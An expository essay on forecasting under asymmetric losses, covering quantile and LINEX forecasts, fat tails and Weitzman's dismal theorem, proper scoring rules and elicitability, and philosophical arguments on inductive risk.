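Suppose demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, each unit of stock costs 1, and running out costs a fixed 1,000. The best stock is 127.2, which runs out 0.33% of the time. If the standard deviation is 20, the best stock is 148.9, which runs out 0.72% of the time. The costs alone therefore don't determine which percentile of demand to stock.

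An organization may also face both a fixed penalty for any shortage and a cost per missing unit, and many combinations of the two justify the same stock. If one unit is one standard deviation of demand, a stock two standard deviations above the mean would suit an organization that loses 44 times the unit cost on every missing unit, or one that instead pays a fixed penalty of about 18.5 times the unit cost.

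### A forecaster whose costs differ from the user's

Even when costs are linear, the percentile that is right for the forecaster may be wrong for the person using the forecast. The table gives the expected loss for three users who act on three forecasts from the same normal distribution. A unit of excess costs 1 throughout, so losses are comparable along each row.

| User's cost ratio | Acts on 100 (median) | Acts on 112.8 (90th percentile) | Acts on 123.3 (99th percentile) |
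|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | **8.0** | 13.8 | 23.3 |
| 9 to 1 | 39.9 | **17.5** | 23.6 |
| 99 to 1 | 398.9 | 60.2 | **26.7** |

A user with equal costs who acts on the 99th percentile loses about three times the minimum. The reverse mistake is worse: a user with a 99 to 1 ratio who acts on the median loses about 15 times the minimum. The user in the middle row does better with a figure that is too cautious for her than with the median.

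One remedy is for the user to supply the costs. Arrow and colleagues discuss a branch that must make decisions for the good of its whole organization but cannot see how they affect the other branches. Headquarters can set "intrinsic prices" for what the branch uses and provides, so that the branch serves the whole organization by maximizing its own net revenue at those prices.

This works when the forecaster has one client. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe electricity markets, where traders use forecasts of renewable power to decide what to bid and system operators use them to decide how much reserve to hold. Each needs the quantile that matches its own costs. If a trader needs the 75th percentile and is given the operator's figure, labelled as a 99th percentile, she can see that it may be too high for her purposes, but she can't work out the 75th from it alone. She needs either the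 75th percentile itself, or a second point, such as the median, together with an assumption about the distribution's shape. For example, if the median is 100 and the distribution is normal, a 99th percentile of 123.3 implies a standard deviation of 10, and so a 75th percentile of 106.7.

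## When extreme losses leave no sensible forecast

Some combinations of costs and beliefs lead to a best forecast that nobody could plan around. Others lead to no best forecast at all.

### When one kind of error costs far more than the other

Under lin-lin loss the best forecast is the a/(a + b) quantile, so it rises towards the top of the distribution as the penalty for being too low grows. How far it rises depends on the *tail*, the part of the distribution that covers rare, extreme outcomes. The table compares a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 to a Pareto distribution, in which rare outcomes can be enormous. The Pareto distribution has a smallest possible outcome of 1 and a mean of 2, and the probability of exceeding any higher value y is 1/y². The exponent, 2, is its *tail index*.

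| Cost of being too low, relative to too high | Best forecast, normal | Best forecast, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 112.8 | 3.2 |
| 99 to 1 | 123.3 | 10 |
| 9,999 to 1 | 137.2 | 100 |
| 999,999 to 1 | 147.5 | 1,000 |

At the most extreme ratio, the forecaster with normal beliefs reports about one and a half times her mean. The forecaster with Pareto beliefs reports 1,000, which is 500 times his mean of 2, even though he sees only a one in a million chance of a higher value.

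If forecasting too high carries no penalty, a higher forecast is always at least as good, so the forecaster has no reason to stop below the largest possible outcome. An airport passenger who cared only about being late would allow 36 minutes, the length of her longest drive, whether that drive came up once in 20 trips or once in a million, so her forecast would no longer depend on the probabilities.

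### Fat tails under LINEX loss

With lin-lin loss, any finite cost ratio gives a finite forecast. LINEX loss may not, because its best forecast, (1/a) · ln E[exp(a·Y)], exists only if the average of exp(a·Y) is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a distribution *fat-tailed* when an average of this kind is infinite, which happens when the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The Pareto, the lognormal (whose logarithm is normal) and the Student-t are fat-tailed, while the normal distribution is not.

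A simple bound shows what goes wrong. Suppose the outcome will be at least y with probability p. Those outcomes alone add at least p · exp(a·y) to the average, so with a positive a the best forecast can't be lower than

y − (1/a) · ln(1/p)

With a = 0.1 and the Pareto distribution above, the one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 1,000 puts the forecast at 862 or more. The one-in-100-million chance of exceeding 10,000 puts it at 9,816 or more. Higher thresholds raise this minimum without limit, so no finite forecast is high enough. Every forecast has an infinite expected loss, and none is better than any other by that measure.

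A fat-tailed distribution can be hard to tell from a normal one except at the extremes. The Student-t replaces the normal when a forecaster has to estimate the spread from a limited sample. With 30 degrees of freedom (a measure of how much data she has), a centre of 100 and a scale of 10, its 95th percentile is 117.0, against 116.4 for a normal with the same centre and scale. If two forecasters used these two distributions and both treated under-forecasting as 19 times as bad as over-forecasting, they would report nearly the same number. Under LINEX loss with a = 0.1, the normal gives a forecast of 105, but the Student-t gives no finite forecast.

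In this Student-t distribution, the chance of exceeding 10,100 is about one in 10⁶⁹, but that chance alone pushes the best forecast above 8,500. Someone given a forecast of 8,500 would learn nothing about which outcomes are likely. The number comes from the exponential loss and an assumption about the tail that no realistic amount of data could check.

A fat tail rules out a finite best forecast only if it is on the side where the loss is exponential. A forecaster with lognormal beliefs who fears forecasting too high has a negative a. Since a lognormal outcome is always positive, exp(a·Y) never exceeds 1, so her best forecast is finite.

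### Percentage errors and tiny forecasts

A badly chosen loss function can also unintentionally lower the forecast. Businesses often score forecasts by absolute percentage error, the size of the miss divided by the outcome. In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

Many daily values in the simulated asset series are close to zero. If the forecast is 1 and the outcome is 0.001, the miss is 999 times the outcome. A forecast close enough to zero will rarely miss by more than the outcome itself. The statistician who reported the true mean each day had an average error of about 258,000 times the outcome, and the pessimist who always said 0.05 averaged about 14,000. A forecaster who gave the meaningless figure 0.0000000001 every day, calm or turbulent, had the lowest average, 1.00. The expected score keeps improving as the forecast gets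 smaller, so if forecasts must be positive, there is no best one.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The exponential average that can leave no sensible forecast under LINEX loss also appears in the economics of climate change. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a person whose consumption falls to a hundredth of its former level values an extra unit 10,000 times as much as before.

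Weitzman asks how much people would give up today for one certain extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. If today's consumption is 1 and Y is the logarithm of future consumption after climate damage, the answer is the average of exp(−η·Y), multiplied by a discount for the delay. This is the average in the LINEX formula with −η in place of a, so very low values of Y can make it extremely large.

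His result rests on four assumptions:

- An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Nothing known in advance limits the damage.
- People know the general shape of the distribution of Y but not its spread, which they must estimate from a finite number of observations.
- Their initial beliefs about the spread s are proportional to s^(−k) for some number k, so large spreads are unlikely but never negligible.

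Under these assumptions, uncertainty about the spread of Y makes its predictive distribution a Student-t, even if Y is normal for any given spread. More data make the distribution's tail thinner, but the probability of a disaster still falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with that size. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore infinite. The economist John Geweke had published an example of the same breakdown in 2001.

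To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption and ties it to a number λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own destruction. If λ is 1,000, people would give up about 1% of consumption to remove a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Under the *dismal theorem*, for any fixed amount of data, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows. But for any fixed λ, enough data would bring that value close to what it would be if the spread were known. Nobody knows what λ is, or whether the available data are enough for it.

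Weitzman applies this to warming. His "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" are a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases eventually warms the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He concludes that anyone who leaves the tail out of a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy has to justify doing so. He accepts that the theorem might also apply to asteroids, pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and a few other risks, though he thinks climate change is the most worrying, perhaps based on "little more than raw intuition".

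### Which assumptions the critics reject

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover many uncertain situations. He sets out his objections in detail in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus rejects Weitzman's assumption that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption. Under that assumption, society should pay whether the chance of impact is one in 10¹⁰ or one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thinks that real societies tolerate a tiny risk of extinction when removing it is ruinously expensive.

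He also doubts that damage is unlimited. Using 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice, he estimates that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He cites a proof by Costello and colleagues that a finite upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity. Weitzman had anticipated this objection, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much harm very high temperatures would do, so the loss of welfare remains practically unlimited.

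Nordhaus also disputes the assumption about initial beliefs. Weitzman's forecaster learns about the spread almost entirely from a sample, whereas climate scientists get most of their knowledge of climate sensitivity from physical principles. Nordhaus further objects that Weitzman obtained his probabilities by averaging the 95th percentiles of 22 studies. If the studies contain partly independent evidence, combining them should give a narrower distribution than this average suggests.

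Finally, Nordhaus questions whether the tail is fat enough in practice. Using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4, plus or minus 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. He calculates that with an index of 3, the average would be infinite only for a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This threshold appears to be one too high, because his estimates describe cumulative probability, and the average is then infinite once risk aversion reaches the index itself. The estimate for all disasters is well above Weitzman's η of 2, but the one for the worst disasters is too close to 2 to settle the question. National collapses are also an uncertain guide to a global one, since a ruined country can still trade with others.

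Even if all four assumptions were true, Nordhaus's objection that the theorem includes no policies would still stand. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would add the same infinite loss to every policy and give no reason to prefer one to another.

The dispute continued in a 2011 symposium, to which Nordhaus and the economist Robert Pindyck also contributed. Weitzman (2011) wrote there that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat tails and catastrophe than to his particular formulation of them.

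### What the repairs assume

Changing one of the assumptions removes the infinity, but Weitzman objects that this replaces it with a large number that depends heavily on the change. The table shows the effect of ruling out outcomes above a chosen limit, using the Pareto distribution from the start of the section. The LINEX forecasts use a = 0.1.

| Largest outcome allowed | Probability ruled out | Mean | Best forecast, lin-lin (99 to 1) | Best forecast, LINEX |
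|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2.0 | 10 | 823 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 2.0 | 10 | 9,754 |

The three rows describe almost identical beliefs. The mean and the 99th percentile barely change, yet the LINEX forecast rises more than a thousandfold.

Nordhaus describes a similar check for building codes. A planner works out how far from a fault to build if she ignores earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then repeats the calculation for once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 and so on. If the distance levels off, she can use it. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best distance, and her answer depends on where she sets the cutoff.

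Truncating the distribution is sometimes a factual claim about the world. Nordhaus's limit on warming, for example, rests on evidence from ice cores. Without such evidence, the analyst has decided that it is acceptable to leave out certain risks people bear. Weitzman objects to treating a probability as exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise.

Capping the loss assigns a finite value to the worst outcome, as Weitzman's λ does, and the results depend heavily on that value. With η equal to 2, he calculates that if λ is 1,000, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. On the same formula, they would give up 33% if λ is 100, which is roughly his figure for one person's life, and 98% if λ is 10,000. The probability of catastrophe is 0.5% in all three cases, but readers who saw only the proposed sacrifices could easily conclude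 that the experts disagreed about the danger.

With a bounded utility function, the badness of an outcome levels off gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point. Anyone who uses one accepts that once things are bad enough, making them much worse hardly matters.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Philosophers have studied whether any rule for weighing such risks avoids unacceptable results. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but works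 with a probability below one in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

They prove that every theory of such choices has one of three defects. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. A *timid* theory sometimes advises against a slight extra risk, however much larger the prize. The third kind of theory denies *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

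The same choice arises for losses. A recklessly cautious person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more. Nordhaus's asteroid is an extreme case because the feared loss is infinite. A person who caps losses has the opposite problem. If she counts all disasters that kill at least a million people as equally bad, she will prefer a 9.9% chance of a billion deaths to a 10% chance of a million. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially hard to defend for losses, since additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

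Bounded value has stranger consequences too. How much it matters to help people here may depend on what happened long ago in distant galaxies, because those events affect how close the total is to its limit. In some cases, a bound can still give more weight to unlikely outcomes. If the total is probably near its upper limit, helping a few people in the unlikely event that history was terrible without our knowing it can count for more than helping everyone alive.

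A forecaster who ignored every improbable outcome would ignore every exact flood height, because the chance that a flood reaches exactly 5.217 metres, or any other exact height, is practically zero. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which sets aside a fixed share of probability at each end of the distribution and uses it only to break ties. But if that share is 0.001%, a catastrophe with a probability of 0.0011% can dominate the decision, while one with a probability of 0.0009% can only break ties.

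Recklessness also has problems. Suppose a gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person values it above every prize it could pay. Whatever she won, she would rather have a new ticket. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that intuitions about enormous numbers may be unreliable, which weakens the case against recklessness. Giving up transitivity would avoid both sets of problems, but then a person could approve of each of the devil's swaps and still prefer her original ticket to the one she ends up with.

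A blog post replying to them, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), rejects the choice. It argues that it isn't irrational to set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as people managed without it for most of history. A forecaster who expects 2 then doesn't have to publish 9,754. But she needs some other way to decide how much protection against the tail is enough, and if she drops the theory whenever she dislikes its answer, she can't use it to correct her intuitions about risks too rare for anyone to have experienced.

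## Scoring rules and why stakes should not move a probability

The loss function that matters to a forecaster is often the one others use to judge her, which she may not know. The choice of loss function decided the ranking in Gneiting's simulated market, where a pessimist who always forecast 0.05 could beat a statistician who forecast each day's true mean. Each day's value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero. That number's variance is 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's value, so turbulent days tend to follow one another. The long-run average value is 1.

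Besides the statistician and the pessimist, the table includes an optimist, who reports 5 every day, and Mr. Bayes, who knows as much as the statistician and reports whichever number is best under the score in use. Scores are averages over 100,000 days, and lower is better. The best score among the first three forecasters is in bold.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
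|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | **14,000** | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician loses to someone who ignores the market on three of the four scores. A squared normal value falls below its mean on about 68% of days, so a forecast of the true mean is usually too high, and the pessimist's 0.05 misses by slightly less on average. Relative error divides each miss by the forecast, which favors the optimist's 5 and heavily penalizes the pessimist's 0.05.

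Gneiting recommends telling forecasters either the score or the functional, and in the second case using a score that suits it. Patton thinks that naming the functional is not enough. When forecasters have different information or imperfect models, two scores that both suit the mean can rank them in opposite orders. He compared US inflation forecasts from professional forecasters with those from the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. The professionals did slightly better under squared error, but the consumers did better under another score that also suits the mean and penalizes errors in one direction more heavily. He would therefore tell forecasters the exact scoring formula in advance.

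### What a score can elicit

A scoring function is *consistent* for a functional if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a better expected score than that functional of her distribution. It is *strictly consistent* if every other report has a worse expected score. A functional is *elicitable* if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. For example, squared error elicits the mean, and lin-lin loss elicits a quantile. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, list the variance and expected shortfall as functionals that are not elicitable.

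*Expected shortfall* is the average outcome in the worst part of a distribution, such as the worst 10% of cases, and banks and insurers use it to measure risk. Suppose one investment is certain to lose 10, and another has a 5% chance of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected shortfall is 10 for both, because half of the second investment's worst 10% of cases lose 20 and the other half lose nothing. If a coin toss decides which one someone holds, the worst 10% of cases consist of a 2.5% chance of losing 20 and a 7.5% chance of losing 10, so the expected shortfall is 12.5.

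If some scoring function elicited expected shortfall, a report of 10 would have the best expected score for each investment. Any report's expected score for the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for the two investments, so 10 would be the best report there too. But the expected shortfall of the coin toss is 12.5, so no such scoring function exists.

Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, describes a solution to this problem. Fissler and Ziegel had proved that a score can elicit expected shortfall together with the quantile at which the worst cases begin. Someone who wants to know how bad the worst 10% of cases would be should therefore also ask for the 90th percentile.

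### Scoring a probability

A credence is the mean of a 0/1 outcome, so any score that is strictly consistent for the mean elicits it. For probabilities and whole distributions, such a score is usually called a *proper scoring rule*. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. They trace the idea back to at least 1952.

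Let p be the forecaster's credence and q the probability she reports. The *Brier score*, from 1950, is the squared error. It is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. (Gneiting and Raftery add the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.) Her expected score is

p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = (q − p)² + p · (1 − p)

Under a squared-error scoring rule, a forecaster's expected penalty is the squared distance between her report and her credence, plus a variance that she cannot change, so she does best to report her credence.

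The *logarithmic score* is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected score is

−p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is (q − p)/[q · (1 − q)]. This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is again lowest at q = p.

Multiplying either score by a fixed stake does not change the best report. A forecaster who pays $1 million for every point of Brier score expects to pay $1 million × [(q − p)² + p · (1 − p)], which is still smallest at q = p. Gneiting notes that adding an amount that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the best report either. If a disaster would cost the forecaster $10 billion regardless of her report, her expected loss rises by p × $10 billion, but it is still smallest at q = p.

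So the size of a disaster does not give her a reason to report a higher probability, as long as her report does not affect the disaster. Some philosophers hold that high stakes can change what a person is justified in believing. If the stakes change her credence, a proper score elicits the new credence.

### Scores that move the report

Stakes do change the best report when they multiply the score in only one outcome. Suppose the Brier score counts ten times as much if the event happens, to reflect the harm of failing to predict it. For a credence of 5%, the table gives the expected score of several reports under the ordinary Brier score, the logarithmic score and this weighted Brier score.

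| Reported probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Brier, ten times heavier if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.2398 | 0.4901 |
| 5% | **0.0475** | **0.1985** | 0.4536 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.2152 | 0.4145 |
| 34.5% | 0.1345 | 0.4552 | **0.3276** |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.6931 | 0.3625 |

If the weight is w, the best report is

w · p / (w · p + 1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and w = 10, this is 0.5/1.45, or 34.5%. The weight multiplies the odds, so odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19. This is a case of a general theorem in Gneiting's paper, which shows that the best report under an outcome-weighted score is the one that would be best under the unweighted score if the distribution were first multiplied by the weights.

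If the forecaster's credences are well calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 events she believes are 5% likely will happen, but her published figure of 34.5% implies 345. Readers can recover the 5% by dividing the published odds by ten, but only if they know the weight she used.

Weights of this kind can also appear by accident. Weather forecasters often report a *skill score*, which divides a forecaster's average score by that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the reference forecast is 5%. Its Brier score is 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not, so dividing by it makes errors count 361 times as much when the event does not happen. On a single forecast, someone with a credence of 20% would get the best expected skill score by reporting 0.07%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper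 even when the underlying score is proper, but add that the advantage of misreporting under the Brier version becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

LINEX loss distorts a probability in a less transparent way. With the error equal to the 0/1 outcome minus the reported probability, its best report is

(1/a) · ln[1 + p · (exp(a) − 1)]

The table gives this figure for four credences and three values of a.

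| Credence | Best report, a = 2 | Best report, a = 5 | Best report, a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 18.1% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 13.9% | 42.5% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 41.2% | 68.3% | 96.8% |

At a = 2, the loss from reporting 0% for an event that happens is about four times the loss from reporting 100% for one that does not. The ratio is about 36 at a = 5 and about 10²⁰ at a = 50.

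When a is 50, raising the credence from 0.1% to 20% adds about 11 percentage points to the report. Raising a from 2 to 50 adds 80 points when the credence stays at 5%. The reported probability is therefore much better evidence about a than about the event. A report of 94% could come from a credence of 5% with a = 50, 74% with a = 5, or 87% with a = 2.

### Judging forecasters by disasters

The public often looks back at forecasts only after something terrible has happened, which is an extreme way to weight outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 2/3 and a mean that changes from case to case. One forecaster knows that mean and reports it, another always reports the overall average of zero, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the correct mean.

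| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the correct mean | **0.67** | 2.12 |
| Always reports zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Adds 2.5 to the correct mean | 6.96 | **1.61** |

Over all cases, the extremist's average error is about ten times that of the forecaster who reports the correct mean, but among the highest outcomes the extremist's average error is smaller. The same reversal occurs when the forecasters give whole distributions and are ranked by the logarithmic score. Lerch and colleagues find that the reversal disappears when the outcomes are predictable enough.

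A scientist who expects to be blamed only for missed disasters has a reason to state higher probabilities than she believes. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

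To avoid rewarding exaggerated forecasts, Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. For example, an evaluator can collect every 5% forecast and check whether the event happened about one time in 20.

Evaluators can also emphasize extremes without giving up propriety. The *continuous ranked probability score* evaluates a predictive distribution by adding up the Brier score for "the outcome will be at most z" over every threshold z. An evaluator who cares about floods can give more weight to high thresholds. She chooses these weights to suit the question before anyone knows the outcome, so every flood forecast counts, including those for dry years. The forecaster who knows the correct mean again does best under this weighted score.

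It is unclear how much such weighting helps. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were generally at least as good at detecting the better forecaster as tests based on weighted scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that weighted scores are still useful when an evaluator cares about only one region of outcomes, since a forecast that does well there may do badly elsewhere. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for point forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes one that scores all forecasters over the same set of events.

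### Asymmetric scores that still elicit the credence

A proper score may penalize a missed disaster more than a false alarm. A small increase in the reported probability q reduces the penalty if the event happens and increases it if the event does not. For the forecaster to minimize her expected penalty by reporting her credence, the ratio of the reduction to the increase must be (1 − q) to q at every q. The Brier score meets this condition, with rates of 2(1 − q) for the reduction and 2q for the increase. Multiplying its penalty by ten when the event happens changes the ratio to 10(1 − q) to q, so she lowers her expected penalty by reporting a probability above her credence.

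The condition fixes only the ratio, so both effects can be larger at some values of q than at others. Consider a score of

2 · (1 − q)³ if the event happens

3q² − 2q³ if it does not

One scoring rule gives a penalty of 2 for reporting 0% when the event happens and 1 for reporting 100% when it does not. If a forecaster's credence is p and she reports q, her expected penalty changes with q at a rate of 6(1 − q)(q − p). This rate is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at q = p. A forecaster with a credence of 5% therefore does best to report 5%, even though a complete miss is penalized twice as heavily as a complete false alarm. Higher powers of (1 − q) can raise that ratio to 10 to 1 or any other value above 2 to 1 without changing the best report.

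Scoring rules can be asymmetric for reasons other than caution. The statistician Robert Winkler argued that symmetric rules do not always reward skill appropriately. The common rules treat a probability of one-half as the hardest case, which makes scores for rare and frequent events difficult to compare. In 1994, *Evaluating Probabilities* introduced a family of asymmetric proper rules that make scores from different situations more comparable, and applied one to a large set of precipitation forecasts.

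An institution that cares more about missed disasters can build that concern into its scoring formula and still receive honest credences. It can then apply its own loss function when it decides what to do.

### Where the incentive runs out

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports her true credence, but the penalty for misreporting may be tiny. Suppose her credence is 0.1% and she reports 1%. Her expected Brier score rises by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. If she pays $1,000 per point, the exaggeration costs her about eight cents. Her expected logarithmic score rises by about 0.0067, or $6.70 at the same price. If she instead reports 0.1% when her credence is 1%, her expected Brier score rises by the same 0.000081, but her expected logarithmic score rises by 0.014.

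According to the online textbook *Scoring Rules*, the logarithmic rule's greater sensitivity to small probabilities could be good or bad, depending on what the evaluator wants to reward. The drawback is an infinite penalty if an event happens after the forecaster gave it 0%. Decision Science News asks what experimenters who pay participants by this rule should do in that case, and mentions that Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when he imposed the penalty. With this adjustment, anyone whose credence is below 0.1% loses nothing by reporting zero.

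Rare events also make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1% on each of a long series of similar questions. Each time the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.000099. When it does happen, the second forecaster's score is better by 0.0179, which cancels about 181 of those small gains. Under the logarithmic score, one event cancels about 254. No such series exists for a single unprecedented catastrophe.

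Raising the stakes by multiplying the score by a million does not change the best report, but it increases the expected penalty for the exaggeration from 0.000081 to 81, so the forecaster has more reason to think carefully.

This assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment. Suppose she receives one minus her Brier score, in thousands of dollars, and is risk-averse, valuing money by its square root. With a credence of 5%, she would do best to report 10.5%, which increases her payment if the event happens. Evaluators can avoid this by letting her score set her chance of winning a fixed prize, because she then wants the highest chance of winning, however she feels about money.

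Her payment may also be worth more to her in one outcome than the other. If the event would leave her poor, and a dollar would then be worth ten times as much to her, a small payment works like the Brier score with a weight of ten on the event happening. If her credence is 5%, her best report is 34.5%, because exaggerating insures her against the event.

A question about human extinction is the extreme case. If the event happens, nobody is left to pay or praise the forecaster. Her score counts only if humanity survives, so w is zero and her best report under the formula is 0%, whatever her credence. Good scores on questions about nearer events may show that she is generally well calibrated, but they do not reward her for answering this one honestly.

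Finally, a forecaster may care about the event and expect her report to influence it. Suppose she believes that raising her reported probability from 0% to 100% would prompt precautions that do as much good as improving her Brier score by 0.2, and that smaller increases would do proportionately less good. Her best report is then her credence plus ten percentage points, so she would report 15% if her credence were 5%. An executive who fears regulation has an incentive to report a probability below his credence.

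If the stakes of the score are ten times higher, she exaggerates by only one point and reports 6%. But if she thinks her figure could help save millions of lives, no payment an evaluator could offer is likely to outweigh that. She will then report her credence only if she values honesty for its own sake or expects to lose her readers' trust by exaggerating.

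## Arguments that stakes belong in the estimate

A forecaster who exaggerates to prompt precautions knows that her published figure differs from her credence. Some philosophers argue that stakes also affect the work of honest scientists, because evidence is never conclusive and someone has to decide when it is good enough.

A single case can test their arguments. Suppose an analyst has two models of some disaster, one giving it a 1% chance and the other 10%. She thinks the 1% model is four times as likely to be right, so she gives it a weight of 80% and the other 20%. Her credence in the disaster is then

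0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the best-known argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and since no hypothesis is ever completely verified, they have to decide when its probability is high enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

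Suppose the analyst has to adopt one model and publish its figure, and wrongly adopting the 1% model would be nine times as harmful as wrongly adopting the 10% model. Multiplying each model's probability of being wrong by the harm of wrongly adopting it gives an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for the 1% model and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the 10% model. She should therefore publish 10%, although she thinks that model is probably wrong and her own estimate, averaged over the two models, is 2.8%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that she has to pick one of the two.

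Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists have to accept hypotheses. In his example, tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a physician to inoculate children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will use the vaccine. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, her decision will be wrong for one of them. The strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If she reports the probability instead, both the vet and the physician can use it.

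On this view the analyst publishes 2.8%. If one reader should take precautions above 2% and another only above 5%, both can act correctly on that figure. Publishing 10% would lead the second reader to take unnecessary precautions, and publishing 1% would leave the first unprotected.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses. He wrote that to determine that a probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a degree of confirmation.

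The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless regress of probabilities about probabilities, while Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, doubts that the regress is vicious. It causes little trouble in the analyst's case. Suppose she is unsure whether the 10% model deserves a weight of 10% or 30%, and thinks the two equally likely. The first weight gives an estimate of 1.9% and the second 3.7%, which average 2.8%, and she can average over further layers of doubt in the same way. She does have to stop checking at some point, and the stakes affect how soon she should, but they are not evidence about what she would find.

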